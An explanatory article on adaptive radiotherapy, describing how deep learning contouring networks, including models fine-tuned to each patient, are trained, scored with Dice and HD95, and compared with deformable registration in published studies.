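# Deep learning models adapted to each patient during adaptive radiotherapy: how they work, how they fail and how they are checked

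## Why radiation plans are adapted during treatment, and how a session runs

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, most often X-rays from a linear accelerator, a machine that turns around the patient and shapes its beam from each direction. *Adaptive Radiotherapy in the Era of Image Guidance and Artificial Intelligence* (Srinivasan and Njeh, 2026) cites estimates that about half of all people with cancer would benefit from radiotherapy at some point in their illness. Adaptive radiotherapy changes the radiation plan during the course of treatment to fit the patient's anatomy on the day. When staff do this with the patient on the treatment couch, they have minutes for work that otherwise takes days. Deep learning now does part of that work, mainly outlining organs on the day's scan.

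The usual network for this task is trained on many patients and used unchanged for each new one. Researchers have also begun to retrain networks on a single patient's scans, so that each patient gets a separate model. Most published results on these models come from stored scans of patients who had already finished treatment.

### Dose, targets and a body that changes

The unit of dose is the gray (Gy), one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram of tissue. A course of treatment splits the total dose into fractions, one per session, because healthy tissue repairs itself between sessions better than most tumours do. Treatment for head and neck cancer often takes six or seven weeks, while some men with prostate cancer now receive 40 Gy in five fractions.

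Before the first fraction, the patient has a planning scan, usually a CT. A radiation oncologist draws outlines, called contours, on it slice by slice. The gross tumour volume (GTV) is the visible tumour. The clinical target volume (CTV) adds tissue where the oncologist suspects microscopic spread, and the planning target volume (PTV) is the CTV enlarged by a safety margin, typically a few millimetres, to allow for movement and imperfect positioning. Staff or software also outline the organs at risk, which are healthy organs near the target. Planning software then searches for beam shapes and intensities that give the PTV its prescribed dose and keep the dose to each organ at risk below its limit.

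The resulting plan fits the body as it was on the planning scan, but the body changes during treatment. Some changes are slow. In head and neck cancer, tumours and lymph nodes shrink, patients lose weight and the salivary glands shift; in lung cancer, a collapsed part of the lung may reopen. Other changes happen from day to day, as the bladder fills, the rectum empties or gas passes through the bowel. Modern plans fit the target closely and the dose falls steeply at its edge, so a shift that would have mattered little with an older, less precise plan can leave part of the tumour underdosed or push the rectum into the beam. Srinivasan and Njeh point to evidence that prostate cancer came back more often in men whose rectum was distended on the planning scan. A full rectum pushes the prostate forward, so on later days, when the rectum was emptier, the prostate may have been behind the planned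 target position.

Moving the couch by a few millimetres before each fraction is standard practice and corrects the patient's position, but it cannot correct for changes in the shape of the patient's anatomy.

### Adapting between sessions and on the couch

*Adapting to the Future*, a paper on practice in Australia and New Zealand, traces the idea of using measurements taken during treatment to revise the plan to Yan and colleagues in the 1990s. In offline adaptation, staff take a new scan partway through the course, make a new plan over the following days and use it for the remaining fractions. This suits slow changes and leaves time for colleagues to review the plan and physicists to test it. Srinivasan and Njeh describe a lung cancer programme in which 63 of 233 patients needed such a replan, and the mean lung dose fell from 14.6 to 12.6 Gy.

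A plan made days earlier can't adjust to changes in the bladder on the day of treatment. Online adaptive radiotherapy therefore includes scanning, contouring, planning and treatment in a single session. A plan library is an intermediate approach, in which staff choose the best fit each day from several plans made in advance. *New Approaches in Radiotherapy* describes a further form, changing the plan while the beam is on, as still under development.

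Two types of machine dominate online adaptation. One takes a cone-beam CT (CBCT), a lower-quality CT scan made on the treatment machine. Varian's Ethos is the best-known example. The other, the MR-linac, combines a linear accelerator with an MRI scanner, as in Elekta's Unity and ViewRay's MRIdian. MRI shows soft tissue far better than CBCT and adds no radiation dose, but it costs more and tends to take longer.

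### A session, step by step

*Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy* (Cui, Chan and Zheng, 2026) describes the sequence on Ethos. Therapists position the patient and take a CBCT. A network outlines the organs that lie against the target and move it, which in the pelvis are mainly the bladder and rectum. The software uses these outlines to warp the planning CT to match the new scan, and applies the same warp to the target contours. A clinician then reviews everything and corrects any errors. Once the outlines are accepted for treatment, they are called approved contours.

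The software needs the density of each piece of tissue to calculate dose. A standard CBCT measures density poorly and an MRI does not measure it, so the software uses a CT-like image called a synthetic CT. On Ethos with standard CBCT, the synthetic CT is the planning CT warped to match the day's anatomy. Varian's newer HyperSight scanner produces images good enough to calculate dose from directly.

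Staff then choose between two plans. The scheduled plan is the original one, with its dose recalculated on the day's anatomy. The adapted plan is newly optimised for the same clinical goals, in the same order of priority. *Solution for the hot spots in adaptive radiotherapy planning for cervical cancer* describes an Ethos workflow in which a separate program verifies the dose of both plans. After choosing a plan, staff take a second CBCT and shift the couch if the target has moved, before turning on the beam. Physicists can also measure a conventional plan's dose in a test object before treatment, but they cannot do this for an adapted plan while the patient is on the couch.

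*Implementing a fully computed tomography-free online adaptive palliative radiotherapy* reports how long each step took for 15 patients in live treatment, all with simple plans to relieve symptoms. Positioning and the first scan took a median of 8 minutes, and automatic organ contouring took less than 2. The clinician's work on the target contour took 5½ minutes, with a range from 3½ to 15½, and varied more than any other step except patient setup. Plan generation took 2 minutes, review and the second scan just over 3, and beam delivery just under 6. Computation accounted for a small share of the total time.

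The choice between plans is often close to a formality. Malygina, Salazar Zuniga and colleagues (2026) reported in *Clinical experience with an online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer* that staff at a German hospital used the scheduled plan in seven of 1,380 sessions. Staff also judge both plans against the same contours, so comparing the plans offers little protection if those contours are wrong.

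Unity gives staff a different choice. They can adjust the existing plan to the patient's current position ("Adapt-to-Position") or revise the contours and replan ("Adapt-to-Shape"). Cui and colleagues report that, for prostate cancer at one Dutch centre, Adapt-to-Position took 15 minutes on average and Adapt-to-Shape took 39.

### Why minutes matter

An adapted plan fits the anatomy at the moment of the scan. While staff correct contours and the optimiser runs, the bladder fills and gas moves through the bowel, so the plan may be somewhat out of date by the time the beam starts. If the second scan shows that the whole target has moved, staff can correct for this by shifting the couch. If the target has changed shape, they must start again or accept the difference. Rushing is also risky, because the clinician has only these minutes to notice that a plausible contour is wrong.

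Landry, Kurz and Traverso (2023), in *The role of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy clinical practice*, reported that early MR-linac sessions took 30 to 70 minutes. Contouring took up to 30 of those minutes, and they called it the main bottleneck. Westerhoff, Raaijmakers and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment time and learning curve analysis of 1.5 T MR-Linac workflows*, found that experience had shortened sessions by four to eight minutes, and that 73% to 83% of sessions, depending on the patient group, finished within 45 minutes. In 2025, a centre that had treated 1,000 patients reported sessions of about 33 minutes in *The Clinical Feasibility and Safety of 1.5 T MR-Guided Daily Adapted Radiotherapy*. New centres are still slower. In *Facilitating 1.5T MR‐Linac adoption*, also from 2025, the first 150 patients spent an average of 48 minutes on the table, and one session lasted almost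 two hours.

CBCT-based sessions are shorter. At the hospital where Malygina and colleagues work, prostate patients now spend a median of 23 minutes in the room, about 10 of them between the start of the scan and the last contour correction, and 93% of sessions end within half an hour. Staff there at first drew the back wall of the rectum by hand every day. Deriving it from the rectum contour with a simple geometric rule cut the mean adaptation time from 16.0 to 10.5 minutes. The prostate is a comparatively easy site, though. *Assessing dosimetric benefit from daily online adaptive radiation therapy for esophageal cancer* reports 21.9 minutes from scan to plan approval for cervical cancer at one clinic, not including beam time. These times are measured between different points, so they can't be used to rank machines. The adaptive sessions all take longer than a conventional session, which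 lasts 10 to 15 minutes.

That is one reason online adaptation remains uncommon. *Feasibility of reusing online-generated treatment plans for adaptive radiotherapy in prostate cancer*, published in late 2025, estimates that roughly six percent of patients in high- and middle-income countries receive it, and attributes this to staffing demands and long sessions. Shepherd, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Online adaptive radiotherapy*, nevertheless describe increasing adoption across Europe, North America, Asia and the Pacific. They want trained radiation therapists to take over much of the daily contouring and plan approval from doctors, whose availability limits how many patients a machine can treat.

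### What patients gain

Online adaptation lets clinics use smaller margins, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse in trial results. MIRAGE, a randomised trial in Los Angeles, tested the effect of a smaller margin in men with prostate cancer. Kishan, Ma and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Guided vs Computed Tomography–Guided Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy*. Men treated under MRI guidance had a 2 mm margin around the target, and those treated under CT guidance had 4 mm. Within three months, 24.4% of the MRI group and 43.4% of the CT group had moderate or worse urinary side effects, while 0% and 10.5% had moderate or worse bowel side effects.

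No patient in MIRAGE had an adapted plan. The MRI group differed in more than its margin, because the machine also imaged the prostate four times a second and paused the beam when the prostate moved out of position. The dose to the rectum did not differ between the groups, which makes it doubtful that the margin alone explains the bowel result. Both patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient had received.

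The ARTIX trial comes closer to testing replanning itself, though its replanning was offline and weekly. In this French trial, which Srinivasan and Njeh summarise, 132 patients with throat cancer received either standard treatment or a new plan every week, intended to spare the salivary glands. After a year, salivary flow was 630 mg per minute with replanning and 584 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two-year survival was 76.9% in both groups. However, one imaging measure of gland function favoured the adapted group.

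In RAIDER, a trial of 345 people with bladder cancer, staff chose a small, medium or large plan each day. Huddart, Hafeez and colleagues (2025) found in *Dose-escalated Adaptive Radiotherapy for Bladder Cancer* that 70% of patients needed each plan at least once, which shows how much a bladder can vary. Of the 114 assessable patients who had both daily plan choice and a higher tumour dose, one developed a severe late side effect that reviewers linked to radiation. The trial met its aim of showing that this treatment was safe. It was not designed to compare the treatment groups, and two-year survival did not differ significantly (80% with the higher dose, 77% in the other two groups combined).

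The strongest case for adapting while the patient is on the couch is probably pancreatic cancer, because the bowel lies against the tumour and moves. In a trial of 136 patients at several centres, which had no comparison group and which Srinivasan and Njeh also cover, doctors gave 50 Gy in five fractions and adapted 93.1% of the fractions. Severe early bowel damage was possibly or probably related to the treatment in 8.8% of patients, and definitely related in none. Srinivasan and Njeh conclude that there is good evidence for improved dose distributions and for fewer side effects in some settings where margins were reduced, but limited evidence on survival. Any benefit to patients from daily replanning may well come partly from the smaller margins it allows, which also leave less room for contouring errors.

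### How software draws a contour, and how researchers score it

A segmentation network assigns each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan to an organ or to the background. The usual design is the U-Net. Its first half condenses the image in stages to capture the broad layout, such as the bladder sitting above the prostate. Its second half restores the full resolution, using connections from the first half to recover fine edges. The network outputs a set of probabilities for every voxel, and each organ's contour encloses the voxels where that organ is the most likely label. During training, an algorithm compares this output with contours that clinicians drew and adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its calculations, to reduce the mismatch. In a population model, the weights then stay fixed for all new patients.

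Deformable registration is another way to contour the day's scan. It computes a displacement for every voxel that warps the planning scan to match the day's scan as closely as possible while keeping neighbouring voxels moving together. Applying the same displacements to the planning contours produces the day's contours. An advantage of this method is that it starts from contours an oncologist drew for this patient, including the tumour's. It works poorly where no smooth warp connects the two scans, such as where a gas pocket has appeared, a tumour has shrunk away or the bladder has doubled in size.

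To judge either method, researchers compare its contours with a clinician's. The Dice score measures overlap. For two volumes A and B it is

Dice = 2 × (volume shared by A and B) / (volume of A + volume of B),

so two bladder outlines of 100 ml each that share 90 ml score 2 × 90 / 200 = 0.90. Size matters a great deal here. Shift a sphere 6 cm across by 3 mm and its Dice score against the original is 0.93; do the same to a sphere of 1.6 cm and the score is 0.72. The clinical error may be identical.

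HD95, the 95th percentile Hausdorff distance, measures the distance between two surfaces in millimetres. A program measures the distance from each point on one surface to the nearest point on the other, then repeats this in the opposite direction. HD95 is the distance below which 95% of these values lie. Ignoring the largest 5% prevents a few stray voxels from determining the result, but it can also hide a small bulge in a place that matters.

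Nachbar, lo Russo and colleagues (2023) used both scores in *Automatic AI-based contouring of prostate MRI for online adaptive radiotherapy*. They retrained a commercial network on 232 MR-linac scans from 47 patients and tested it on stored scans of 20 other patients.

| Structure | Dice, median (worst patient) | HD95 in mm, median (worst patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 0.97 (0.80) | 2.7 (24.6) |
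| Rectum | 0.91 (0.77) | 6.9 (36.8) |
| Prostate | 0.86 (0.71) | 5.0 (10.0) |
| Seminal vesicles | 0.77 (0.52) | 4.4 (15.3) |
| Penile bulb | 0.73 (0.45) | 5.6 (15.4) |

Five oncologists rated the contours and found 80% acceptable without changes, 16% in need of minor changes and 4% in need of major changes.

### Where a population model falls short

These results are good for a typical patient, and the figures in brackets show the results for the others. In one man, the rectum contour was almost 4 cm off over part of its surface. In another, the oncologists gave the bladder contour an average score of 3.4, where 4 meant unusable. The prostate, which the beam must hit, received the worst average score of any structure. None of the 20 men had an artificial hip, a common cause of distorted images, so the results may overstate how well the network performs.

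Tumours are harder for a network to outline than organs. Bladders are similar enough between patients for a network to learn their common features, but a tumour can sit almost anywhere and take almost any shape. The edge of the CTV also depends partly on an oncologist's judgement about spread that no scan shows. Ethos therefore uses a network to outline the neighbouring organs and registration to outline the target.

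CBCT images add to the difficulty because soft tissues barely stand out from one another and metal in the teeth causes streaks. Networks also have few reliable contours to learn from, since clinicians rarely draw on CBCT scans outside adaptive treatment. One remedy is to give the network the registered planning contours along with the new scan. Physics World's *AI framework overcomes segmentation challenges for online adaptive radiotherapy* describes a test of this approach on stored scans of 37 head and neck patients at a single institution. In that test, the combination located organ surfaces more accurately than registration or a network alone.

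Srinivasan and Njeh warn that a network can fail silently when a patient's anatomy, the scanner or the hospital's contouring habits differ from what it learned, and that an error in a constant direction could bias every adapted fraction. A population model also can't learn from the patient being treated. If it mistakes a loop of bowel for bladder on Monday, it is liable to do so again on Tuesday, and the clinician must make the same correction while the patient waits on the couch. By Tuesday, however, the hospital has a careful set of planning contours for this patient and an approved set from Monday. Fine-tuning uses these contours to train the existing network further on that patient's scans.

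## Retraining a contouring network on one patient's scans

Fine-tuning briefly continues a population model's training on one patient's scans. As in the original training, each update, called an iteration, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, which measures the mismatch with the approved contours. One pass through all the training scans is an epoch. Fine-tuning uses only a single scan or a handful, and usually a different learning rate, which sets the size of each shift. Researchers often cut this rate to a tenth of its original value so that training on one patient does not erase what the network learned from the others.

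The oncologist finishes the planning contours some days before the first fraction, and a computer fine-tunes the population model on the planning scan. At the first fraction, the fine-tuned model outlines the day's scan, and the clinician corrects and approves the outlines. After the session, the computer has a second scan with approved contours, this one from the treatment machine, and trains the model again. The updated model outlines the scan at the second fraction, and the cycle repeats until the end of the course.

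Elmahdy and colleagues (2020), in *Patient-Specific Finetuning of Deep Learning Models for Adaptive Radiotherapy in Prostate CT*, wrote this loop as a recursion:

M_j = Φ(M_{j−1}; I_{j−1}, S_{j−1})

Here M_j is the network for session j, and M_{j−1} is the network for the session before it. I_{j−1} is the scan from that earlier session, and S_{j−1} is the set of contours on it. Φ is the training procedure, which takes M_{j−1}, I_{j−1} and S_{j−1} and returns M_j. M_0 is the population model, and I_0 and S_0 are the planning scan and its contours. Each update uses only the newest scan, so older scans affect M_j only through the weights of M_{j−1}.

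Elmahdy and colleagues trained their population model on 379 patients and tested the loop on stored scans of 18 patients from another hospital. Each update took less than an hour. Scanners and contouring habits differ between hospitals, which makes this a demanding test. But some of the errors that fine-tuning corrected may have come from the change of hospital rather than from anything particular to the patient.

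### Overfitting on purpose

A network overfits when it matches its training scans so closely that it does badly on others. Developers normally work hard to prevent this because they want a network that works on new patients. Chun, Park and colleagues (2021) argued in *Intentional Deep Overfit Learning (IDOL)* that adaptive radiotherapy is an exception, because the next scan will come from a known patient whose planning scan and contours are already on file. Poor performance on other patients doesn't matter if the model is used only for this one.

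They expressed the idea as a loss with a population term and a patient term. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_l · (1/N) Σ E(f_θ(x), y) + λ_p · (1/K) Σ Θ(f_θ(x′), y′)

In the population term, x is a scan from one of N other patients, y is the clinician's contour on it, f_θ(x) is the contour the network produces, and E measures the mismatch. The patient term has the same form, but it uses a penalty Θ in place of E, and x′ and y′ come from one of K altered copies of this patient's own scan and contours. The software makes each copy by warping the planning scan at random and applying the same warp to the contours. The factors λ_l and λ_p weight the two terms.

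In practice, Chun and colleagues minimised the terms one after the other. They first trained on planning CTs from 60 patients for 50 epochs, which took 20 minutes. For each of 20 further patients, they then trained for another 100 epochs on warped copies of that patient's planning CT, which took about 20 seconds. On stored later replanning CTs from these 20 patients, the average Dice score was 0.847 with the population model and 0.935 after tuning. The second stage uses no other patient's scans, so only the starting weights and the short training time keep the network close to what it learned from the first 60 patients. Chun and colleagues also used this two-stage training to generate synthetic CTs and sharpen MRI scans.

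The clinic wants the network to overfit to the patient, but training on one scan can also make it overfit to that day's anatomy. If the bladder was half full on the planning scan, the network may learn that this man's bladder always ends at a certain height above the prostate. The random warps help prevent this because the network never trains on exactly the same anatomy twice. How well they work depends on how closely they resemble real changes in the patient's anatomy.

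### How much to change, and for how long

Elmahdy and colleagues retrained only the last layers of their network, a common precaution when data are scarce, because a network with few adjustable weights is less able to memorise its training data. Roughly speaking, early layers detect edges and textures, and late layers combine them into organs, so retraining only the last layers can do little more than recombine features that the population model already extracts.

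Later comparisons favoured tuning the whole network over taking this precaution. Smolders, Lomax and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-specific neural networks for contour propagation in online adaptive radiotherapy*, fine-tuned networks on the planning CTs of five lung cancer patients and tested them on nine later CTs of each. Tuning all layers instead of only the last raised average Dice for the organs at risk from 0.872 to 0.919 and lowered HD95 from 6.2 to 4.0 mm. Chen, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Specific Auto-Segmentation of Target and OARs via Deep Learning*, also got their best results by tuning the whole network.

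Chen and colleagues tested their method on one man, the first prostate patient their hospital treated on a RefleXion machine, which takes a good-quality CT before each session. The tuned network reached Dice scores of 0.88 for his prostate, 0.93 for his bladder and 0.86 for his rectum. The population network averaged 0.63 over all structures, but it had been trained on scans from 56 patients treated on ordinary machines, so part of the improvement probably came from adapting to a new kind of scan.

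The number of iterations is harder to choose. Elmahdy and colleagues tried 500, 2,000 and 5,000. At 5,000, most of the average results held steady, but in their larger network the spread of errors for the seminal vesicles, two small glands behind the prostate, was about five times as wide as at 2,000. This suggests that training went badly wrong in a few patients. Too much training can't be the whole explanation, because the spread was just as wide at 500 iterations. With 18 patients and such a small structure, one or two bad contours could account for it. The wide spread is still a warning, because each patient relies on a single model, and a good average doesn't help a patient whose model fails.

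Smolders and colleagues showed why a fixed number of iterations can fail. When they trained on a patient's unaltered planning scan, accuracy on that patient's later scans rose to a peak and then declined. The peak came after 700 iterations in one patient and after 3,500 in another. A clinic can't find this peak, because doing so requires approved contours on scans the patient has not yet had.

To fix this, the researchers randomly altered the planning scan during training, using small rotations, changes of scale, local deformations and added noise. Accuracy then rose higher in all five patients and levelled off without falling, so the researchers could set a generous limit of 50,000 iterations for everyone. This is probably the most useful practical finding of the early work, although it comes from only five patients.

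More recent studies use other patients to decide in advance when to stop fine-tuning. In *Personalized deep learning auto-segmentation models for adaptive fractionated magnetic resonance-guided radiation therapy*, Kawula, Marschner and colleagues (2025) used stored MR-linac scans of 151 people with abdominal tumours. They trained population models on 107, tried fine-tuning settings on 23, and applied the best settings unchanged to the remaining 21. A hospital would also have to choose its settings in advance. The results from the 21 give a fair estimate of accuracy for patients like the 23, but the method does not protect a patient who would have needed a different stopping point.

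### The latest scan or all of them

After the first fraction, the network can be retrained on only the newest scan or on every scan so far. Elmahdy and colleagues retrain recursively on only the newest scan, which keeps each update equally short but may overwrite what the network learned from earlier scans.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-specific daily updated deep learning auto-segmentation for MRI-guided adaptive radiotherapy*, trained a network on each patient's first MRI and updated it after every fraction with all the scans to date. They also constrained the training to keep the volume, length and centre of each predicted organ on the latest MRI within a plausible range. In six patients, the average Dice score was 0.90, compared with 0.74 for the same kind of network without updates and 0.63 for deformable registration.

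Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving segmentation precision in prostate cancer adaptive radiation therapy*, compared tuning on all of a patient's scans so far with updating on one new scan at a time. They pre-trained a network to outline the prostate CTV on stored CBCT scans from 21 men treated on Ethos, then fine-tuned it for each of five others. At the fifth fraction, the pre-trained network without tuning had a Dice score of 0.938. Tuning on the first fraction alone raised this to 0.971, and tuning on the first four together raised it to 0.978. Updating with one new scan at a time gave practically the same score, 0.976. Each update took about 100 seconds with the newest scan and up to 420 seconds with all four.

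Kawula and colleagues measured the effect of extra scans in more organs. They tuned one set of models on the planning MRI and another on the planning MRI plus the first four fractions. Both sets had the same total number of weight updates, so the second had more varied data but no more training. They also trained networks from random starting weights on the planning MRI alone. The table gives median Dice scores on the fifth fraction of the 21 test patients, with median HD95 in mm in brackets.

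| Organ | Population model | Tuned on planning scan | Tuned on planning scan and four fractions | Planning scan only, no population model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duodenum | 0.51 (16) | 0.74 (8.7) | 0.78 (6.2) | 0.56 (19) |
| Bowel | 0.67 (25) | 0.75 (14) | 0.82 (11) | 0.61 (32) |
| Spinal canal | 0.75 (14) | 0.83 (6.0) | 0.85 (3.1) | 0.82 (4.5) |
| Aorta | 0.76 (22) | 0.86 (6.0) | 0.88 (3.0) | 0.76 (12) |
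| Stomach | 0.86 (7.7) | 0.88 (6.1) | 0.90 (4.0) | 0.71 (15) |
| Left kidney | 0.91 (4.9) | 0.94 (2.9) | 0.94 (2.6) | 0.91 (3.3) |
| Liver | 0.93 (7.3) | 0.95 (5.7) | 0.95 (4.5) | 0.94 (6.3) |

For most organs, the planning scan gives most of the gain in overlap, and four more scans add a few hundredths. The bowel is an exception, as expected for an organ that looks different every day. Networks without a population model gained more from extra scans than others did, which may be why daily updating helped so much in Li and colleagues' study.

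Accuracy levelled off at a similar point in other studies. In Chen and colleagues' patient, it improved little once the network had more than four scans to learn from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test‐time adaptation‐driven patient‐specific auto‐segmentation*, used 530 stored CBCT scans from 20 women and found that one or two fractions were enough for structures with clear edges and little movement, while the small bowel and rectum needed four or five. Elmahdy and colleagues, however, found no gain from further scans for the rectum in men with prostate cancer. Gas and stool change the rectum's shape from day to day without much pattern, so earlier scans may be a poor guide to its shape on later days.

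The practical value of daily updating therefore depends on the length of the course. The women in the Wang study had 25 fractions or more, so a model that reaches its best performance after five sessions can be used for most of their treatment. A man who has prostate radiotherapy in five fractions gets that model only for his last session, so the tuning on the planning scan matters most for him.

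### What the population model contributes

If a patient's own scans are informative enough, a network might be trained on them alone, without a population model. In *Patient specific deep learning based segmentation for magnetic resonance guided prostate radiotherapy*, Fransson, Tilly and Strand (2022) trained a separate network for each of 17 men, using a single scan per man. The last column of the table gives results for the same approach in the abdomen, where Dice scores are close to the population model's for several organs.

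A clinician judged the contours less favourably. Kawula and colleagues asked a senior radiation oncologist to grade them without knowing which model had drawn them. The oncologist would have used 70% of the tuned models' contours unchanged, compared with 53% of the population models' and 23% of those from networks trained without a population model. Contours from this last group had ragged borders, which take a long time to correct even when the overlap with the reference contour is good. The population models' errors tended to be easy to fix, such as an extra lump of neighbouring tissue. Among the tuned models' contours, 5% needed major corrections and none was unusable, while 16% of the population models' contours needed major corrections and 5% were unusable. One person's grades are weak evidence, but they are more relevant to the work at the treatment machine than a Dice score is.

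So a starting model matters, but what it was originally for seems to matter much less. Ferreira Silverio, Brunekreef and colleagues (2026) compared starting models in *One-shot patient-specific fine-tuning of a non-specialized autosegmentation model*, a conference abstract from the Netherlands Cancer Institute. They trained some models to outline the CTV of rectal cancer on MRI, using 5, 10 or 30 patients, and others to outline the main CTV of head and neck cancer on CT, using between 5 and 1,033 patients. They also started from TotalSegmentator, a general-purpose network for outlining structures all over the body, which they gave no population training on CTVs. They then tuned every model on one scan of each test patient, 14 with rectal cancer and 25 with head and neck cancer, and tested it on later scans.

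Before tuning, the head and neck model trained on five patients had a median Dice score of only 0.12, and the one trained on 1,033 patients reached only 0.64. Tuning on a single scan of the patient being treated raised the five-patient model's score to 0.91, a larger improvement than came from training on 1,033 patients. The other specialised models did about as well after tuning. TotalSegmentator reached 0.89. For rectal cancer, tuning raised the five-patient model's score from 0.82 to 0.92, and TotalSegmentator also scored 0.92.

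Older work suggests the same. For target volumes, Smolders and colleagues started from a network that could outline only organs and replaced its final layer. Wang and colleagues pre-trained theirs on pelvic CTs without contours. The tuned model may need little more from its predecessor than a general ability to process this kind of image. If so, a hospital could make patient-specific models for a rare tumour without first collecting hundreds of cases. However, the figures in the abstract are medians, which would not reveal a few bad failures.

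Adding the patient's earlier scan to a large training set does not have the same effect as fine-tuning on it. Clark, Hardcastle and colleagues (2025), in *A general model for head and neck auto-segmentation with patient pre-treatment imaging*, added earlier scans from 110 patients. The average Dice score for the main tumour rose from 0.17 to 0.36, still far below the 0.65 they got by laying the old contour over the new scan with only shifts and rotations. Each patient's scan was one of 176 in training, whereas fine-tuning uses only that patient's scan in the last stage of training. *Incorporating patient-specific information for the development of rectal tumor auto-segmentation models* (2024) covers another approach, which supplies the earlier contour as an extra input each time the network runs.

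### What the tuned model has learned

Some of the improvement comes from learning where clinicians stop outlining an organ. Oncologists at an MR-linac outline only the part of the aorta near the target, because the dose further away is too low to matter. A population model cannot predict where they will stop, so its Dice score drops when it correctly outlines a few more centimetres of aorta. Kawula and colleagues concluded that their networks learned these end points for the aorta, spinal canal and bowel through tuning. For the aorta, HD95 fell from 22 to 6 mm, and much of that must come from agreement about where to stop. This leaves the clinician less to delete, but it does not make the outline near the tumour more accurate.

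For a CTV, this copying of decisions is the aim, because the edge is partly a matter of judgement. In prostate cancer, for example, the contour depends on how much of the seminal vesicles the oncologist chose to include. Hwang and colleagues describe the daily task as maintaining the initial contour as the anatomy shifts, not deciding again what the target should be. A tuned model can reproduce the decision made for this patient, whereas a population model can at best produce an average of many oncologists' decisions. This probably explains the large gains for head and neck targets in the Dutch abstract.

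Deformable registration also carries that decision over and needs no training, so it is a stricter comparison than the population model. The results are mixed. Smolders and colleagues found that registration and the tuned network performed about equally for the lungs. Registration did better for the heart and oesophagus, and slightly better for target volumes. The tuned network did better for the spinal cord and, overall, for the organs at risk of five head and neck patients. In one lung patient, whose tumour changed shape during treatment, the tuned network's target contour was far worse than usual. Registration also did badly, though less so. The network had only one image of the tumour and no general information about how tumours change.

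The networks of Smolders and colleagues outlined a scan in 12 to 20 seconds, while registration took well over two minutes. But the networks ran on a graphics processor and the registration on an ordinary processor, so a faster registration program might close much of the gap.

For the five men in the Hwang study, the CTV contour had a Dice score of 0.977 with registration and 0.978 with the best tuned network at the fifth fraction. The study describes its method as superior, but none of its statistical tests on contour accuracy found a difference from registration. With five patients, the test used could not have given a significant result, however large the difference. The gap was wide in the Wang study, where the tuned models scored 0.92 for the bladder and 0.82 for the rectum even before any further adjustment to the day's scan, against 0.83 and 0.70 for registration.

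Both groups worked with CBCT scans from Ethos machines, so the type of scanner can't explain the disagreement. Registration has more trouble with the targets in cervical cancer, which move with the bladder and bowel, than with the prostate, which keeps its shape fairly well. The reference contours also affect the comparison. At many centres clinicians produce the approved contour by correcting a registered one, as they did in the data of Kawula and colleagues. Where they leave the registered line alone because it is good enough, registration matches the reference perfectly, and any method that draws a different line scores lower.

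### When the computer does the work

Training times range from seconds to hours, depending on the hardware, the size of the network and the number of organs. Kawula and colleagues needed up to an hour per model, and they used a separate network for each organ, so a full set takes several runs. The patient does not have to be on the couch during training, so *Feasibility study of adaptive radiotherapy for esophageal cancer using artificial intelligence autosegmentation* (2023), a simulation of treatment on an MR-linac, scheduled every update between two fractions. With one fraction a day, even a slow update can finish overnight and leave time for somebody to check the new model. The patient waits only while the finished model runs on the day's scan, but even that took Hwang and colleagues 110 seconds on average, including image preparation, which is longer than one of their updates with a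 single scan.

Wang and colleagues do part of the computing while the patient is on the treatment couch. Their model adapts to the new CBCT before contouring it, which adds about 29 seconds to the session and leaves no time to test the adapted model before use.

At the other extreme, a hospital can tune the model only once for each patient. In *Integration of AI-Based Synthetic CT Generation and Auto-Segmentation*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned a population model on each prostate patient's planning CT before the first session and used the result for all later fractions. This gives up the gains from daily updates, but staff have only one new model per patient to check, and errors in one day's contours can't affect the next day's model. In 21 test patients, reviewing and correcting the contours took 12.5 minutes per case, compared with 69.5 minutes for drawing them by hand. About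 5% of the test fractions needed much more correction than the rest, mostly because of severe bowel gas or an extremely full or empty bladder.

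## When the day's anatomy differs from the scans the model learned

A patient-specific model learns a patient's anatomy from one or a few scans. On most days the anatomy looks much as it did in those scans, and the model does well. When gas stretches the rectum or the bladder is nearly empty, the clinician has the most to correct and would gain most from a good first contour, but the training scans may not show the patient in that state. The slow cases in the Feng study were days like this, with severe bowel gas and extreme bladder volumes. The relevant radiotherapy studies all used stored scans, so they measure contour error but not how a clinician at the machine would have responded to it.

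### Rectal tumours over five sessions

Rectal cancer is a hard test because the tumour sits in the wall of an organ whose contents change daily. In *Incorporating patient-specific information for the development of rectal tumor auto-segmentation models*, Kensen, Simões and colleagues used 243 MRI scans of 49 patients who had received five fractions of 5 Gy on an MR-linac in Amsterdam. Two radiation therapists outlined the GTV on every scan afterwards, when no patient was waiting for treatment. They drew it on the scan from fraction 1 with advice from two oncologists and a radiologist, then copied it to the later scans and adjusted it. The same therapist outlined all of a patient's scans, which should make these reference contours more consistent than those from routine treatment.

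The researchers used 29 patients for training, 10 for choosing settings and 10 for testing. They compared a population model that received only the day's MRI, a similar model that also received the contour from fraction 1, and two kinds of fine-tuning. One tuned the population model once, on fraction 1. The other, cumulative tuning, made a new model before each session from all the patient's earlier fractions. The table gives HD95 in mm on fractions 2 to 5 of the test patients.

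| Approach | Median | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 22.0 | 6.1 | 76.6 |
| Earlier contour as an extra input | 9.9 | 2.5 | 38.2 |
| Tuned on fraction 1 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 17.8 |
| Tuned on all earlier fractions | 4.8 | 1.7 | 26.9 |

In 10 of the 39 test sessions, the population model's contour did not touch the tumour, and in two more the model drew no contour. It was a weak baseline, trained on only 29 patients, and other groups have reported better population models for this task, so tuning would probably improve a good model by less than the table shows. Supplying the earlier contour helped the network locate the tumour, but the edges it drew were still imprecise. Tuning improved the edges as well, presumably because the network learned how each patient's tumour looks against its surroundings.

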